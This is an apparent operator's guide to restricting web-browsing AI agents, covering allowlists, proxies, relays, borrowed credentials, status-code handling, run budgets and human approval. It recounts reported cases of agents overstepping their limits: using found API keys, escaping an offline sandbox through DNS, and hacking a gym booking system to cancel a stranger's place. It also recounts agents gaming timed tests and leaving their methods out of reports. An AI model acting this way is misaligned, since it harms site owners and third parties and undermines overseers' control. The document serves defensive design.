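Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that OpenAI's agents used the German wiki to trade answers on a timed test, which appears to support the objection. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch*, the agents had much less time from the second round on, but some also received questions that others had already answered. An agent with plenty of time could also have saved effort by copying an answer, so this doesn't show that the time limit was the cause. Separating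 the two explanations would require giving agents the same questions with no time limit.

Agents also break rules when nobody is pressuring them. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated economies. The models broke rules in 10.1 to 29.5 per cent of cases, depending on the model, without being asked to. When other characters pushed them to break rules, the rate rose for five models, in one case from 18.0 to 33.2 per cent, and fell for the other three. The pressure came from those characters rather than from a time limit, so the results bear only indirectly on deadlines. They do suggest that the effect of pressure depends on the model, and that agents would still break rules fairly often without it.

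*PropensityBench* (2025) tests time pressure more directly, with deadlines that range from months away, through less than ten minutes away, to already passed. An operator can run a similar test by giving an agent the same tasks with short and long deadlines and comparing how often it tries something improper.

If the short deadline makes things worse, the operator can lengthen it or stop telling the agent about it. A hidden deadline should put less pressure on the agent, but it also gives the agent no chance to finish its writes or report what it has found. As a compromise, the operator can close the agent's access to outside sites a minute before the run ends, leaving that minute for the report. An agent that becomes reckless in the last minute then can't reach anyone else's server, though it might become reckless a minute earlier if it knows when the access will close.

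## Restricting where the agent may go

A destination scope determines where an agent can send requests. A request cap or a deadline would not reliably have stopped the attempted break-in at the US Education Department, because neither restricts where requests go. The operator of a research agent can choose among three broad policies, and the safer ones leave more questions unanswered.

### An allowlist, the open web or stored copies

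| Policy | Answers the agent loses | Harm it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of named hosts | Those found only on unlisted sites | Misuse of a listed site |
| Open web with exclusions | Very few | Misuse of any site that nobody thought to exclude |
| Stored copies of pages | Anything not stored, too recent or produced only on request | None at the original sites, provided there is no other way out |

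An *allowlist* names the permitted destinations, and the enforcement point refuses all others. For the housing question, it might hold the statistics office, the housing ministry and one international database. The cost depends on how many sites a question needs and whether other sites could stand in for them. Suppose the list covers 90 per cent of the sites that users' questions call for. A question that needs one particular site then fails 10 per cent of the time. A question that needs four particular sites, such as a comparison of four countries' own figures, fails 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 per cent of the time. If any one of three sites would do, though, the agent loses only 0.1³ of the answers, or one in a thousand. (Real losses will be higher, because the sites missing from a list are mostly obscure ones, and an obscure question may have no other kind of source.)

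An agent on the open web with exclusions can visit any host that isn't on a list, so it loses access to very little. But this policy reverses the fail-safe default, so the agent can also visit any site that somebody forgot to exclude.

The operator's own software can collect pages in advance, so that the agent reads stored copies and never contacts the site. The agent then can't overload the site or break into it. But the copies go out of date. If the operator refreshes them daily and a table changes once a month, the copy is wrong for about half a day in thirty, or under 2 per cent of the time. A copy of a share price is almost always wrong. Data that a site produces only on request is harder still to store. To answer the question about school counsellors, the agents needed particular combinations of year, measure and state, which a copy of the site's front page doesn't contain.

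The developers that have moved to stored copies describe the drawbacks only in general terms. OpenAI says that live internet access isn't necessary for training and "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Operators can take only limited encouragement from this, because they can't choose what their users ask the way a developer can choose training questions to suit its copies. Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline and gave up others, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

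An operator can measure its own loss by running past questions with known answers under each policy. If 20 questions out of 200 fail under the allowlist and succeed on the open web, the true loss is probably between 6 and 15 per cent. For most research tasks, the best policy is probably to combine stored copies of the pages that agents use most with an allowlist for live requests.

### One way out

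Any of these policies needs an enforcement point, and for web traffic this is usually a *proxy*, a program that receives the agent's requests and sends them on. The agent's machine should have no other connection to the outside, or the proxy is optional. When the agent asks for the statistics office's housing page, a strict proxy does the following:

1. It looks for the exact name of the host on its list and refuses the request if the name isn't there.
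2. It looks up the host's network address itself, and refuses if the address turns out to belong to the operator's own internal network.
3. It checks the path (the part of the address after the host), the method, the credentials and the amount of data in the request.
4. It sends the request. If the reply is a *redirect*, which directs the requester to another address, the proxy goes back to step 1 with the new address.
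5. It passes the page to the agent.

The name has to match exactly because a loose rule, such as "anything ending in stats.example", also allows "fakestats.example". The lookup in step 2 has to happen at the proxy because a lookup itself sends a message to the outside world. In September 2026, an unguarded lookup let an OpenAI agent get past its restrictions.

Step 3 is harder than it looks because most web traffic is encrypted. A proxy that only forwards encrypted traffic can read the host's name but not the path, the method or the data. To check those, the proxy has to decrypt each request and encrypt it again, which requires the operator to install the proxy's certificate on the agent's machine. It is simpler to give the agent no network connection, only a fetching tool that takes an address and runs outside the agent's sandbox.

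The *method* is the kind of request. GET asks for a page, while POST sends data, such as a completed form. An agent that only looks things up rarely needs POST, and blocking it prevents some embarrassing accidents. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one in which Claude Haiku 4.5, while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. In another test, the same model had clear instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it predicted that one more confirmation page would appear. A proxy that blocked POST would very likely have prevented both accidents, regardless of the prompt.

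GET requests can do harm too. The injection at the Education Department was an ordinary request for a page, with an attack written into the address. That part of the site takes only three values, so a proxy can require exactly one of each and allow only digits. This rule would have refused the injection and six of the nine odd requests that preceded it in the examples that Cable and colleagues published. It would have let through the other three, which used the state numbers 0, 99 and 999. Someone who knows the site has to write such a rule, so an operator can do it for ten important sites but hardly for a thousand.

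Limiting the length of a request restricts how much information an agent can put in it. Anthropic puts length limits on some of its fetching tools for this reason, but several Claude models used free link shorteners to get around them. The proxy should therefore reapply every rule, including the length limit, after a redirect.

Agent platforms offered some of these restrictions in 2025, though vendors change such settings often. The cloud version of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had no internet access by default. Developers could give it access to a list of domains and limit it to read-only requests. Anthropic's Claude Code could run commands in a sandbox whose traffic went through an outside proxy, and the user had to approve each new domain. The proxy filtered traffic by domain but did not inspect its contents. Anthropic's hosted fetching tool would open only addresses that had already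 appeared in the conversation, for example in search results, so an agent using only that tool could not have guessed its way to the address one digit away from the housing table.

The operator also has to check that the restrictions are actually in place. In July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment.

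### Relay services

An operator might add a web archive to the allowlist because old versions of official pages are often useful. If the archive also fetches new pages for anyone who supplies an address, the agent can use it to read almost any site on the web, and the proxy will allow this because every request goes to the archive.

The agents that used urlquery.net and Arquivo.pt reached other sites in the same way. IT-Online, citing OpenAI's statement, reports that the company's agents retrieved statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare through third-party browsing and download services. The downloaded material appears to have been public, so the relay did little harm, but it would have bypassed an allowlist just as easily if the material had been private.

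An operator should treat permission for a relay as permission for every site the relay can reach, and refuse the relay if any of those sites would not be allowed. Sometimes a narrower permission is enough. Arquivo.pt, for example, handles new requests through ArchivePageNow, which is separate from its collection of stored pages. A proxy that can check paths could allow the collection and block ArchivePageNow. It could also check the original address of each archived page the agent requests against the same allowlist.

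Many relays are easy to miss, such as translation sites, text converters, tools that turn a page into a document, and chatbots that search the web. All of these can return material from other sites. A host is a relay if a visitor can give it an address, a question or some code and get back what another site returned, and the operator can check for this before adding the host.

Relays are also the main argument against allowing the whole web except for a list of excluded sites. If there are a hundred relays and the operator excludes 95, the agent can use any of the remaining five to reach nearly every site on the list, so the list blocks very little. If an allowlist omits five of a hundred useful sites, the agent loses access only to those five.

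### Keys that belong to somebody else

A host list also doesn't restrict how the agent identifies itself to a permitted host. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that its models had reached data from the US Census Bureau. Outlook India reports that the agents used developer credentials they had found online. The data was public. A sensible allowlist for American statistics would include the Census Bureau, so a proxy that checked only the host would have let these requests through.

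An agent that uses someone else's developer key can harm the key's owner, even when the data is open to everyone. The key usually identifies the person or company that asked for it, and the service counts requests against it. The agent can use up the owner's allowance or get the owner blocked, and the bureau's records then list the agent's requests as the owner's.

The data was less clearly public in the Victorian health case, where OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to retrieve the reporting system's configuration and aggregate survey statistics. How much of this should have been accessible depends on the policies of the Victorian Agency for Health Information, and an agent couldn't have known the answer in the middle of a run.

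Both cases suggest the same rule, that an agent may use only the credentials its operator issued for that run. The agent then does not have to judge what a stranger's key was for.

The best way to enforce the rule is to have the proxy supply credentials instead of the agent. The operator registers for its own Census key and stores it at the proxy. When the agent sends a request to the Census Bureau, the proxy removes any credentials the agent has attached and adds the operator's, so a key the agent has found never gets past the proxy. This works smoothly when credentials are in the header, a standard part of the request. If they are in the address or the data, the proxy needs a list of the values that each site accepts.

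Some websites give every visitor a credential, which makes the rule awkward to apply. The New South Wales statistics bureau's crime map sends one to the browser to load its data, and the map would stay blank if the proxy removed it. Anthropic found two cases in which Claude Mythos 5 used such credentials, usually called tokens, to get public data that the authorities charge for. In one, the model took working tokens from the settings that a local government's property map sends to browsers, then queried the map's server directly. In the other, a state agency's dashboard gave every visitor a token, and the model used one to query the database without paying.

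A site that gives a browser a token to draw a map is letting the visitor see the map, which hardly amounts to permission to query the database behind it. A workable exception would let the browser use a token automatically for the page that supplied it, but forbid the agent from copying the token into its own requests. Operators can enforce most of this by running the browser on a separate machine, hiding its stored tokens from the agent, and denying the code runner access to that host. They must also prevent the agent from running its own scripts inside the browser.

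### The Medicare portal would have been on the list

Before anyone knew of the breach, an operator writing an allowlist for questions about Australian spending on medicines would have put the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service near the top, because it is an official source for spending totals.

Anews reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files on the portal. The agent was on the right host, so an allowlist of hosts would have permitted the visit and, judging from the published accounts, the break-in too. A tighter scope that allowed only the portal's normal forms, filled in with their normal values, might have stopped the break-in, but outsiders can't be sure without seeing the requests.

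In a similar case, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool during an evaluation when the tool returned an error. The model found a flaw in a script on the server, used it to run commands and completed its calculation. Here too, the agent broke into a host it was permitted to access.

For a site that only serves documents, it is usually enough to restrict the agent to GET requests to that host. A site that runs queries for its visitors needs tighter limits. The operator can write a small tool that takes a year, a region and a type of medicine, checks each against a list, and builds the request. The agent then never writes a URL for that site, so it can't put an attack in one. A stored copy is safer still because there is no server to attack, but it contains only tables that someone has already requested.

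Building the small tool takes perhaps a day of a programmer's time for each site. That is worth doing for a source that a fleet of agents visits thousands of times a day, but not for one that a single user needs once.

### An ordered list of alternative sources

Restrictions of this kind will send agents looking for alternative sources more often, and the operator can do much of that looking in advance. For questions about housing, the list might be:

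1. The statistics office's stored tables, refreshed every night.
2. The statistics office's live site, housing pages only, GET only, at most 20 requests.
3. The housing ministry's annual reports, GET only, at most 10 requests.
4. An international database, through a tool that takes a country and a year, with the operator's own key.

The order puts the most authoritative source first, and the cheapest way of reaching it before the others. The proxy can enforce this order by allowing access to each entry only after the one above it has failed. Enforcement is worthwhile when a later source should be used more carefully, for instance because it charges for each request. Otherwise the order can be advice to the agent, since every entry is permitted.

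Entries on the list should be independent of each other where possible. If the international database gets its numbers from the same statistics office, it will help when the office's site is down but not when the office has never published the figure. If the office has refused access to a table, a second address for that table doesn't belong on the list.

An agent will eventually find a good source that isn't on the list, such as a regional housing agency's report in the search results. It can then send a proposal to add the source to a component outside the agent. The proposal should contain the exact address, what the agent expects to find there and which listed sources have failed. Simple checks can immediately reject proposals for relays, hosts that need a login, and hosts that have already refused requests during this run. A person or a predefined rule must approve any others.

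An approved addition should be as narrow as the proposal. It should cover one host and path, allow only reading, and expire when the run ends. If it applied to the whole fleet, one careless approval would open the site to a thousand runs. Sources that keep coming up can go on the permanent list after someone has reviewed them properly.

Checking proposed additions to the list takes time. If the fleet makes 1,000 runs a day, one run in ten proposes an addition, and each proposal takes two minutes to check, checking takes 200 minutes a day. That is manageable, but if one run in two proposes an addition, it takes nearly 17 hours, and people who have to approve 500 requests a day stop reading them. An operator in that position needs to start with a longer list.

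### Terms of use and robots.txt

Somebody should read a site's terms of use before the site goes on the list, because the terms may forbid automated visits or set conditions on them. The operator can turn many conditions into settings. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has long asked automated visitors to identify themselves and to send no more than ten requests a second, and a proxy can enforce both requirements. But a person has to decide whether the operator meets a condition such as "for personal use only".

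Agents do not reliably follow such terms on their own. Cable and colleagues found aggressive activity aimed at federal websites, including those of the White House, the Justice Department and the SEC, and at state agencies in five states. This activity sometimes violated the sites' explicit usage policies, though they identified no case in those records in which agents got information that wasn't public.

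*Robots.txt* is a short text file that a website keeps at a fixed address. It lists the parts of the site that automated visitors, either all of them or specific ones, should stay out of. Website owners have used it since the 1990s, mainly to steer search engines. The internet's main standards body published a formal version in 2022.

A robots.txt file does not block access, and a visitor that ignores it gets the page as usual. The 2022 standard explicitly states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation, so a missing file or an unlisted folder does not mean the owner has agreed to access. Anyone can read the file, so a careless owner may reveal the folders she most wants people to avoid by listing them.

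Robots.txt also may not fully cover agents. It is meant for crawlers, which are programs that work through a site by following its links. A developer can argue that an agent fetching one page for one person is more like a browser. Site owners cannot be sure that robots.txt will keep their pages out of AI search results.

An operator can avoid the argument by having the proxy read each site's robots.txt file and refuse requests for the paths it disallows. This enforces the site owner's request, at least for that operator's agents. The agents will miss some answers, since sites often use the file to keep automated visitors away from their search pages. If those answers matter, the operator can ask the owner for permission and record the exception.

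### OpenAI's changes to internet access

OpenAI has tightened its models' access in stages, and after the Australian breach it went further than an ordinary operator could. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It restored a narrower way to run code, then reviewed the other workloads one by one. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI also redrew its network boundaries so that an agent can't gain internet access just by taking over one workload.

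The company replaced the live web in frontier training with what it calls an "offline world", a searchable store of saved pages where models can still practise browsing. On 20 September an agent got out of it. Ynet's Hebrew report *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* describes a task as ordinary as the one about skin medicines. The agent had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a post. The search tool didn't produce the answer, and the network blocked direct requests to other search engines. The agent then found a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates site names into network addresses, and used it to question an outside chatbot. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France.

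The monitoring system raised an alert within about 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop didn't work as intended, people were unsure whether to end the experiment, and it ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since added two separate blocks and says either one would have prevented the access. Having two is sensible because a mistake in one is no longer enough to let the agent out.

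OpenAI now requires the boundary around an agent to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. The company paused frontier training for 11 days, resumed it on 1 October, and announced the policy on 23 October in a post that ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes.

OpenAI tested its block on internet access by having its own agents look for weaknesses. It had kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, because it can't run or supervise experiments without them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services and gained limited internet access through them. OpenAI wrote on 23 October that the agents found no route to the internet that they could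 easily exploit while hiding it from the monitors. Both accounts can be true if the routes were difficult to exploit or easy to notice. OpenAI says it has since patched the software and tightened the restrictions.

Most operators have no comparable team, but they have the same kinds of connection, such as those to a logging service or a software installer. Each belongs on the allowlist with its own paths and methods, because otherwise it is a way out that the list doesn't cover.

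Anthropic made a similar change in October and removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations. It also built tools that detect and block unsafe web requests. In a test, these tools stopped all the cases the company had reported, but the test was easy to pass because the company already knew about those cases.

OpenAI's policy applies to training, and its customers' agents can still browse the live web. The company plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget notes that OpenAI hasn't described those safeguards.

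## What the agent should do when it is refused or runs out

Some runs will end without an answer even when the limits are well chosen, because a site is down, a page needs a login or the agent has used all its requests. If the operator has not specified what the agent should do then, the model decides from a conversation that contains only an unanswered question and a list of errors.

### A response to each kind of failure

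Web servers label each reply with a three-digit *status code*. The IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force) defines these codes in its standards for HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to talk to each other. An enforcement point can read the code and apply most of these rules without consulting the model:

| Failure | Usual code | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply in time, or a server error | None, or 500, 502, 503, 504 | Retry within the cap and the deadline | The fault may clear up by itself |
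| Too many requests | 429 | Wait as long as the server asks, or leave the source if the deadline comes first | Asking sooner adds to the load |
| Page not found | 404 | Try the next approved source | Guessing other addresses can turn up files that nobody meant to publish |
| Login required | 401 | Stop at this source, unless the operator issued a login for it | The owner admits only account holders |
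| Access denied | 403 | Stop at this source | The server understood the request and refused it |
| Bot check | Varies | Stop at this source | The owner wants to keep automated visitors out |
| Unlisted destination | Set by the operator | Return to the approved sources | The operator has not permitted this one |
| Cap or deadline reached | Set by the operator | End the run | More attempts need a person's decision |

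A 429 (Too Many Requests) reply can include how long to wait before trying again. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) gives an example with a wait of 3,600 seconds. An agent with a ten-minute deadline should leave that source at once. The operator's other runs should also send it no requests for that hour, because a site often counts all requests from one gateway together.

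Logging in can help after a 401 code, which means that the request "lacks valid authentication credentials", according to the standard as quoted by Cloutier (2023) in *RFC Errata*. After a 403, logging in again makes no difference, according to MDN's reference page *403 Forbidden*.

"Stop at this source" means that the agent makes no further attempt during the run to get the refused material from that site, whether through a relay service, a key found elsewhere or a second address for the same page. It must not keep looking for a way in, because it may well find a security flaw that lets it in. The IETF describes the kind of flaw that SQL injection exploits as "extremely common, in spite of being easy to prevent". The agent can still go to the next approved source.

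The refusal should also apply to the whole fleet for at least a day. Otherwise, 1,200 runs with the same question will each request the same page and be refused.

### Codes that mean something else

Sites do not always use the codes as the standards intend. According to *New HTTP status codes*, some sites used 509 for the same purpose before 429 existed, and Twitter used 420, which had no official meaning. A blog post, also called *403 Forbidden*, describes 403 as a good generic code for anything "not allowed", so a 403 can cover many kinds of refusal. Some sites also send a login form or a bot check with the code 200, which normally means success, so the enforcement point has to check the page for things like a password field.

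When a response's status code and page text call for different rules, the enforcement point should apply the stricter one. This will lose some answers. If a site sends 403 for rate limiting, for example, the page might have been available an hour later. Somebody can read that site's documentation and add an exception for it.

A 404 can also conceal a refusal. MDN notes that server owners may send it instead of a 403 when they don't want to reveal that a page exists. The response in the table, going to the next approved source, is safe whether the page is missing or hidden.

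### The gym class

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man identified only as Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book him into a popular morning class at his gym. The assistant was OpenClaw, an open-source agent program running on Anthropic's Claude. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes the class as sold out.

The assistant could have accepted "the class is full" as an answer and passed it on with the date of the next class. Instead, it found a flaw in the booking software and used it to reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. The gym's website showed members a limit on how far ahead they could book, but the underlying system did not enforce it, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*.

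According to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class that week and asked whether the assistant could move him to the top. The assistant removed the customer in first place and described this as a test of whether the software checked who was cancelling whose reservation. The software did not check, so Andrew moved up to third. He told the assistant to undo the change, and it replied that it couldn't. The other customer would have to rejoin at the back of the list.

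This story calls for caution because it rests largely on Andrew's account and his assistant's messages. He works for a company that sells AI products, which has led to public scepticism, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. Neither Anthropic nor the booking software's developer had responded to requests for comment when Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* appeared. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour", and that nobody had specified which version of Claude was involved.

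If the account is right, the table of failures would not have prevented the cancellation, because the request succeeded and the agent received no relevant refusal. An operator therefore also needs a rule for unwelcome answers, such as "if the class is full, join the waiting list and report the position".

A narrow booking tool would enforce that rule. It would let the agent book Andrew a class within the gym's published booking period or add him to a waiting list, but would have no function for cancelling anyone else's place. A request cap would have helped little, since one request was enough to remove the other customer.

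### What the Australian Signals Directorate recommends

The next day the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency responsible for cyber security, commented on the report and called the behaviour *specification gaming*, which means achieving an objective by a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent. It advised individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review and approve the agents' actions, particularly when the agents deal with other users or third-party services.

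The first piece of advice would not have helped Andrew, because booking a gym class sounds low-risk. The risk came from what the assistant could do to the booking system. The advice about other users fits the case better. If the assistant had asked first, Andrew could have stopped it, but he had no right to give approval, because the place on the waiting list belonged to somebody else.

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance recommends that agents stop by default in uncertain scenarios and refer the issue to human reviewers. It also recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.

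These two recommendations depend on each other. An agent that stops only when it is uncertain has to recognise its own uncertainty, and the gym assistant's published messages show no sign that it hesitated before the cancellation. The operator should therefore make the agent stop when a program detects certain events, such as a 403, an exhausted cap or an attempt to change another person's record.

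The guidance suggests ranking actions by their likely impact and by how easily someone can reverse them. By that measure, cancelling a stranger's place should have needed approval even though the task was trivial. In a separate notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentions logs of actions and outcomes, and mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent.

### How a run should end

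Suppose the agent looking for the housing figure has tried every source on its list. A good stop then goes like this:

1. The enforcement point closes the run's access and refuses any further request.
2. The surrounding program calls the model once more, this time without tools, so the model can only write text.
3. The program records why the run ended, using one of a few fixed names, and attaches the enforcement point's log to the model's report.

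The second step keeps the model from responding to the refusal by trying something else.

The fixed names tell people and other programs what to do next:

| Final state | Meaning | Would more attempts help? |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | The agent found the figure at a permitted source | Not needed |
| Not obtainable by permitted means | The approved sources lack the figure or refuse to give it | No, unless something changes |
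| Out of requests or time | The limit came before the agent had tried every source | Possibly |
| Awaiting a decision | The agent has asked a person for something specific | Depends on the decision |
| Fault | A tool or an approved source was not working | Yes, once it works again |

If the program recorded the last four simply as "failed", someone might rerun them all, including those that would only be refused again.

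For the housing question, a useful report might read:

> Last year's figure is not available by permitted means. The stored tables have no row for last year. The statistics office's live site returned 404 for last year's table. The housing ministry's report requires a login. The international database ends with the year before last. The run used 6 of its 100 requests. The agent does not know whether the statistics office has finished the figure or whether the ministry's report contains it.

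This message tells the user what the agent tried and which source refused it. She may have a login for the ministry's site, or know someone there. Its last sentence also keeps her from concluding that the figure does not exist, which the agent cannot know.

The facts about requests and refusals should come from the enforcement point's log. A model writing from memory can leave things out, as the agent on Tencent's cloud did when it described its harmless task without mentioning its methods. The model should add an explanation of what remains unknown.

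### Making "not obtainable" a valid result

The operator should accept "not obtainable by permitted means" as an answer, and count it as a success when it is true. If only a number counts, the agent has little reason to stop, and the people who run it have a reason to loosen its limits. For example, if 5 per cent of questions can't be answered by permitted means, a team with a target of answering 98 per cent can only reach it by having its agents guess or break the limits.

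Training that rewards only answers has the same effect on the model, and some researchers have looked for better ways to score it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most tests encourage guessing, because "I don't know" scores zero and so does a wrong answer. They propose telling the model how confident it must be before answering, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs

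t / (1 − t)

With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60 per cent sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it does better to respond "I don't know". At 80 per cent it would average 0.2 points and should answer.

This discourages guesses but not break-ins, because an agent that takes the figure from an unsecured government server may have good reason to be confident in it. The grader also has to check how the agent got the figure.

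*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 trained to follow its answer with a separate account of whether it had kept to its instructions. The account was scored only for honesty, and admitting a violation did not lower the score for the answer. When the model had misbehaved in its answer, it often admitted this, and training made the accounts modestly more honest. Such accounts are a useful addition to the log, but they can't replace it because the model doesn't always admit misbehavior. They also come too late to prevent a break-in, since the model writes them after it has acted.

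### Who may grant more

A hand-off passes the decision about continuing to a person. Different people should be able to grant different things:

- The person on duty can grant more requests or time, up to the fleet's shared caps.
- Whoever maintains the list of permitted destinations can add one.
- The holder of an account can let the run use it, if the site's terms allow that.
- Only a site's owner can give permission to go past a refusal.

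The user who asked the question can supply useful information, but she is a poor choice to approve new destinations because she wants the answer. With a personal assistant like Andrew's, the user is also the operator, which is a reason to set the limits before the task begins.

The approver needs to see the exact request the agent wants to send, including anything it would change, along with the earlier refusals, the budget used and the agent's reason for expecting the next attempt to work. Everything except the reason should come from the enforcement point, because the agent may describe a 403 as "one source was temporarily unavailable".

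An extension should be as narrow as an approved addition to the list of destinations. Somebody can check an extension such as "Twenty more requests to the ministry's folder of annual reports, reading only, until 15.10, for this run", but "Continue" is too vague to check. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends limiting an agent to the exact resources, operations and timeframes it needs.

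Extensions should never be automatic, because an automatic extension removes the limit. If a cap of 100 requests doubles each time the agent reaches it, the cap is 3,200 after five extensions. If nobody answers a request for an extension, the run should end. For example, if the agent asks at six in the evening and the approver arrives at nine the next morning, the program can save the agent's notes overnight. If she agrees to the extension, the program can start a new run with only the remaining budget plus whatever she grants.

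A site's refusal doesn't have to be permanent. In 2013 the people revising the HTTP standard discussed a rule that a client should not repeat a refused request with the same login. A message on the IETF mailing list records a proposal to change this to "should not automatically repeat", because something elsewhere might have changed since the refusal. For example, the ministry might have emailed to grant the agent access. A person can then reopen the source and record why.

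### Budgets that renew themselves

Even if an operator refuses every extension, automatic restarts can give an agent a new allowance each time it runs out. Many companies use a supervisor, a program that restarts other programs when they stop with an error. Suppose an agent uses its 100 requests in ten minutes and stops with the error "limit reached". If the supervisor restarts it with a new allowance each time, the agent runs 144 times a day and sends 14,400 requests without any run exceeding its cap.

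A new session can have the same effect if the software counts requests per session. So can a helper with its own budget, or a per-tool counter that resets after each success. The agent doesn't have to intend this. It may start a helper because the task divides naturally in two, and the helper gets its own budget.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators do not always see the helpers an agent starts. It also describes systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and keep relying on that approval after it is out of date. It recommends prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges. It also recommends prohibiting them from delegating without approval, unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

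It is best to attach the budget to the task. When a person submits a task, the operator's system gives it an ID and stores the number of requests left and the end time under that ID, where the agent can't access them. Every restart, session and helper uses the same ID. The enforcement point checks what is left before each request and subtracts the request before sending it, so a crash can lose requests but can't give the agent extra ones.

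Suppose the housing task has a limit of 100 requests, which restarts don't reset. The main agent uses 60 and sets aside 20 of the remaining 40 for a helper. The helper crashes after using 5, so its replacement gets 15. If the main agent then crashes too, it restarts with the 20 it had left.

The agent must not be able to choose the task number, because a new number would give it a new budget. The supervisor also has to read a run's final state before restarting it. It can restart a run that ended in a fault, but never one that ended as "out of requests" or "not obtainable". The record of refusals should also be stored under the task number, so that a restarted agent doesn't repeat requests to sites that have already refused it.

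A user can still submit the same question as a new task. The system can first show her the earlier report and a date when another attempt might make sense, such as the day of the statistics office's next release. If she goes ahead anyway, the fleet's shared cap on requests to each host still applies.

### When people approve without reading

A serious objection to hand-offs is that people who receive many of them stop reading and approve them all. If an operator relies on approval to limit the agent, that limit then has no effect, even though the record shows that a person agreed to everything.

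The objection is right about frequent hand-offs, which can lead a reviewer to approve requests without looking. This is hard to detect from the results, because if one request in a hundred is improper, a reviewer who approves everything is still right 99 per cent of the time. The Australian Signals Directorate lists network egress (traffic leaving the operator's network) among the actions that may need a person's approval. If each web request needed approval, a single run capped at 100 requests could require 100 decisions from the reviewer.

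Hand-offs to a reviewer therefore have to be rare, and an unsuccessful run should normally end with the agent stopping. Many questions don't need a reviewer. Nobody on the operator's side can approve getting past a bot check or cancelling a stranger's booking, so the enforcement point should refuse those requests without asking anyone. If forty runs request the same new source, one person can decide once whether to add it to the list of allowed sources.

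The number of requests sent to a reviewer each day needs a separate cap. If a careful decision takes five minutes and the reviewer has two and a half hours a day, the cap should be 30. If an agent needs a 31st decision that day, it should end its run and report what it would have asked for. This will stop some useful searches early. If that happens every day, the operator needs more reviewers or a better list of sources.

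A second language model can help sort the requests, as long as it can only refuse them or pass them to a person.

An operator can also check whether reviewers are still reading. The simplest check is how long they take, because nobody can read a page of refusals in four seconds. A better test is to mix in some invented requests that any attentive reviewer would reject, such as one that uses a stranger's key. A reviewer who approves 6 out of 20 of these is probably also missing a substantial share of the real requests that should be rejected. The enforcement point has to recognise and discard the invented requests so that approving them has no effect.

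## Choosing the numbers and testing that they hold

The caps of 20 and 100 requests in earlier examples were only illustrations. An operator can get real numbers by recording its own agents at work, in five steps:

1. Record runs on typical tasks, and keep those that found the right answer by permitted means.
2. Plot how many of them had succeeded after each number of requests and each number of minutes.
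3. Set the cap where further attempts add few successes.
4. Add a margin.
5. Measure again when the model or the task changes.

### Recording the runs

The recorded tasks need known answers so that someone can tell which runs succeeded. They also need a much looser limit than the operator expects to end up with, because the recording can't show whether a run that hit the limit would have succeeded with more requests. If every run stops at 50 requests, every recorded success will have finished within 50, and a cap of 50 will appear to lose no successful runs.

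*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats runs that reach a fixed step limit as *censored*, meaning their outcome is unknown, rather than as failures. It does count runs that end because the model produced malformed output as failures. An operator who finds more than a few censored runs should raise the recording limit and repeat those tasks.

Someone should read the longest successful runs before using them to set the cap. These runs determine how high the cap is, and they are also the most likely to include an improper method, because agents tend to try ordinary methods first. If an agent got its figure on request 140 by using a stranger's API key, counting that run as a success raises the cap and gives later runs enough requests to do the same.

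The recording has to count requests at the same point where the cap will count them. A browser can send dozens of requests for images and scripts when an agent opens a single page, so a cap based on tool calls would be far too low if the gateway counts every request.

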